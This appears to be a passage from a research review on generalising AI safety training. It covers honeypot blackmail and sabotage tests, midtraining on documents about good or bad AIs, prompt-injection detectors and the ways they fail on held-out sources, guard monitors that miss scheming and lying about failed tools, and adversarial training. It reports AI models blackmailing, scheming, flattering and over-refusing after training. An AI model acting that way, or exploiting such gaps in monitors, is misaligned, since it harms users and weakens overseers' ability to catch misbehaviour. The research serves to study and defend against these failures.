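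On a broader automated assessment covering many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on the advice data had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour of the models compared, ahead of those trained on either amount of honeypot data. Because all these models started from Claude Sonnet 4, this is the study's best evidence that training data unlike the test generalises further.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypot scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on them. A developer who ran only the blackmail test would have missed this. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the one between versions of Sonnet 4.

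### Tools that nobody used

Safety training can also be too uniform in its format. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement-learning tasks for safety contained a harmful request and either no system prompt or a short, simple one. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's message the same but made the system prompts longer and more varied, and added definitions of software tools that were not useful for the request. Mixing in these altered tasks still made the model improve faster on the honeypot tests, by a small but significant amount.

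The classifiers that ignored changes to the question were trained on prompts that never varied, and a model that has learned to be careful only in plain chats may have a similar problem. Kutasov and colleagues changed the tools and the system prompts together, so their experiment doesn't show which helped more.

In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 also behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar scenarios the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including stories about AIs that behave badly. The model seems to have learned from its safety training partly how Claude behaves, and less about how any AI should behave.

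### Documents and narrow domains

Anthropic tried to change those expectations by training models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and synthetic fictional stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the honeypots. A large, well-built set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

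OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents in which AIs choose well. It trained a second copy on documents in which AIs choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then got the same reasoning training and no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked as expected. In more realistic chats, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests with software tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. On one chat benchmark, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that any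 discussion of the subject may help a model learn good behaviour later.

The two companies' findings are closer than they look. OpenAI's good documents helped on only a few tests, but one of those was a blackmail scenario. Anthropic also used many kinds of document and followed them with safety training, while OpenAI used a single published collection of similar scenarios and left out safety training. Either of these differences could explain why the results differ.

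However, narrow data can generalise well. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which synthetic conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement-learning data. A generator wrote each conversation from one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, and one of 12 domains, such as law, and each conversation had its own scoring criteria. The resulting model did better than a model trained on standard data with the same amount of compute in 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and significantly worse in three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

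They then restricted the 5% to conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. When they instead left out all health and science conversations, the model improved on health evaluations.

So a dataset can cover only one subject and still teach behaviour that carries over to others. But the health conversations varied in the kinds of good judgement they called for and, like Anthropic's advice data, rewarded weighing a difficult situation properly. Synthetic data that varied in subject but always called for the same simple refusal might do much worse.

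### Holding out a whole source

Developers also train separate classifiers to catch malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, before they reach a model. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model has to process. Reported scores are often close to perfect, but the test examples usually come from the same datasets as the training examples.

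Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this flatters the classifiers. Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on the internal states of four language models. Because one dataset was tiny, Fomin merged it into a similar one, leaving 17. The test then removes one dataset at a time:

score<sub>i</sub> = M(f<sub>−i</sub>, D<sub>i</sub>)

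where D<sub>i</sub> is the dataset left out, f<sub>−i</sub> is a classifier trained on all the others, and M is a measure such as accuracy.

The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes examples from every dataset into both training and testing. With whole datasets held out, its AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

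Part of this drop may come from how Fomin calculated the AUC, by pooling the scores of 17 classifiers. A pooled AUC can be low even if each classifier ranks its own test examples well, because their scores may be on different scales. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
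| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The size of the drop was hard to predict. It was about one point on SafeGuard and 25 points on Jayavibhav. The base model also made a large difference. On InjecAgent, another held-out dataset, the probe for Llama caught 98.9% of attacks, while the probe for the smallest model caught none.

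One likely explanation is that the probes learned to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies one of them also predicts the label. Every Mosscap example, for instance, includes the same system prompt and secret password. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

Fomin also looked for individual features that depended on particular datasets. If feature j has weight w<sub>j</sub> in the full classifier and w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> when dataset i is left out, its retention is

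r<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub>

A value near 1 means the feature stays useful whichever dataset is missing. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. With a cut-off of 0.5, 28% of the 50 most influential features on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3-27B counted as shortcuts. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% to 56% on Llama.

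Fomin doesn't claim that these features caused the drop. Removing the 14 shortcuts found on Llama changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, also left most of the gap. The gap also appeared in datasets with mixed labels, averaging 12.5 points on five of them, so it wasn't confined to datasets with a single label.

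Many of these prompts are not synthetic. Enron is a collection of real company emails, while software assembled the InjecAgent examples from parts. Fomin's study shows that a classifier can come to depend on patterns specific to the sources of its training data, and text from a generator has strong patterns of this kind. The study did not compare real sources with synthetic ones, so it can't show that synthetic data is worse.

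A team with synthetic data can run the same test by treating each generator, template family or seed collection as a source. It should tag every example with its source when generating it, and hold out all the paraphrases of an example together. Fomin warns that the test understates the gap when the datasets share a method, so the result may still be too optimistic. Accuracy on plain harmful requests was 71.1% when Fomin held out the two datasets of such requests one at a time, and 44.6% when both were held out together.

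### Fixing only the examples a team wrote itself

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how well prompt-injection detectors handle changes of subject and format. They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts. GPT-4o-mini had reworded all the harmless prompts and written some of the attacks. The best detector, built on the language model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data. It did slightly better on attacks written by GPT-4o-mini than on attacks from outside datasets, and the difference was larger for the simplest detector, which used only word counts.

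The change-of-subject test used medical, legal, financial and programming text. A detector built on the smaller DistilBERT caught nearly all attacks in the first three subjects but only 43.5% in programming. In legal text it caught 99% of attacks but also flagged about a quarter of harmless passages, though that share varied a lot between training runs. An overall score would have hidden that the detector missed attacks in programming text and raised false alarms in legal text.

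Format changes mostly caused false alarms. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts and wrapped them in a data format, surrounded them with other text, or put an official-looking heading in front. DeBERTa flagged 81% of the results as attacks. The prompts were already a hard test because they came from a set of harmless questions about security topics, and DeBERTa flagged 38% of that set in its original format.

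Shire and Kim then tried to reduce the false alarms by adding 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. They tested on prompts written to fixed guidelines and on prompts taken from public collections of conversations and instructions.

| Detector | Harmless test prompts | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written to guidelines | 48.1% | 0.1% |
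| DeBERTa | From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written to guidelines | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | From public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The added examples almost eliminated the problem for similar prompts but did little for prompts from other sources. The smaller improvement for DistilBERT could be chance. A team that had written its own test prompts would have thought the detector was fixed. Even the combined figure for DeBERTa fell by about half, from 38.3% to 18.4%.

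False alarms on the public prompts showed no clear trend as the number of added examples of the same kind rose from 100 to 419. Adding harmless prompts from public collections is the more promising fix, but Shire and Kim didn't try it. The cyber-misuse probe's score on deployment and vendor conversations rose considerably when conversations from those sources were added to its training data.

### Does more varied data make a better monitor?

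*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of variety more directly. The researchers trained a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and decides whether it is safe, on data that deliberately left out seven kinds of bad behaviour. One language model wrote responses at different levels of harm, and another judged how harmful they actually were. The researchers then set the guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

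| Unsafe conversations | Share the guard caught |
|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 90.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% |

The guard caught an average of 31% across the seven new kinds. (The paper's headline figure of 39% also includes the familiar kind.) Its failures with tools arose because every tool call in the training data succeeded and had the label "safe", so the guard was never trained on an example of an assistant lying about a failed call.

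To see whether variety would fix this, Feng's team added other kinds of bad behaviour to the training data. Adding one kind sometimes helped with another, but often only because the two were similar, such as the two kinds of dishonesty about tools. They therefore compared two ways of using the same six kinds to detect a seventh:

- train six guards, each with one of the six kinds added, and count a conversation as caught if any of them flags it
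- train a single guard with all six kinds added.

If variety has a benefit beyond similarity between kinds, the single guard should do better. It did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same on most other kinds. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data helps with some new failures but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

The comparison probably understates the benefit of variety a little. Each of the six guards may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they could raise up to six times as many false alarms as the single guard. If the single guard caught the same number of unsafe conversations with fewer false alarms, that would itself be an improvement. The mixed results fit the probe coverage study, in which only some kinds of case could substitute for others.

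They also tried adding a detector for conversations that look unlike the training data. With two such detectors, the average across the seven new kinds rose from 31% to 39%. But unfamiliar conversations are often harmless, and one version flagged 98.4% of safe conversations after translation into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to that detector's training data cut this to 7.6%, so a very small amount of the right data can fill a known gap.

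### Synthetic prompts that improved robustness

In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that existing methods make each training prompt as hard as possible but start from too few kinds of prompt. They had a generator write 1,000 varied prompts for each harmful behaviour in a standard collection. They gave these prompts to the model they wanted to protect, had a judging model score its responses, and kept the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour. They then combined this data with an existing adversarial training method.

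They justify this with a bound on the difference between a model's average loss on real harmful prompts and on generated ones:

|R<sub>real</sub> − R<sub>generated</sub>| ≤ 2Mε

Here M is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the generator never produces certain kinds of prompts that make up 10% of the real ones, ε is at least 0.1 and the bound allows a difference of at least 0.2M, so the guarantee can only be made tight by improving coverage.

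The tests covered 100 harmful behaviours and five kinds of attack. These are the results for Llama3-8B.

| Training | Behaviours broken by at least one attack | By the attack most like the synthetic data | By each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 98% | 30–99% |
| Best earlier method | 77% | 77% | 1–4% |
| Synthetic prompts only | 88% | 23% | 4–88% |
| Synthetic prompts and adversarial training | 36% | 32% | 0–8% |

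The combined method cut the worst-case figure to less than half that of the best earlier method. The gap was even larger for Qwen2.5-14B, at 18% against 75%. Using synthetic prompts alone left Llama3-8B open to an attack that its training data didn't resemble.

However, all of the advantage over the earlier method comes from one of the five attacks, and Hu and colleagues generated their training prompts in the same way as that attack. On the other four, the earlier method was at least as good overall. The experiment shows that synthetic data can make a model robust to a kind of input that earlier training missed, but it gives less reason to expect robustness to kinds that the generator also misses.

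The variety of the training prompts and how they were selected both contributed. As the number of different prompts for each behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the attack most like the training data fell from 54% to 22%. In another comparison, training on the 16 highest-scoring prompts for each behaviour stopped that attack 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the 16 lowest-scoring prompts. Even one high-scoring prompt for each behaviour did better than 16 low-scoring ones.

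This verifier selected prompts the model handled badly, so it added the cases most needed for training. A verifier narrows data when it favors typical examples. But models trained this way also became more cautious. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share that Llama3-8B answered fell from 66% to 46%, about the same as with the other adversarial-training methods.
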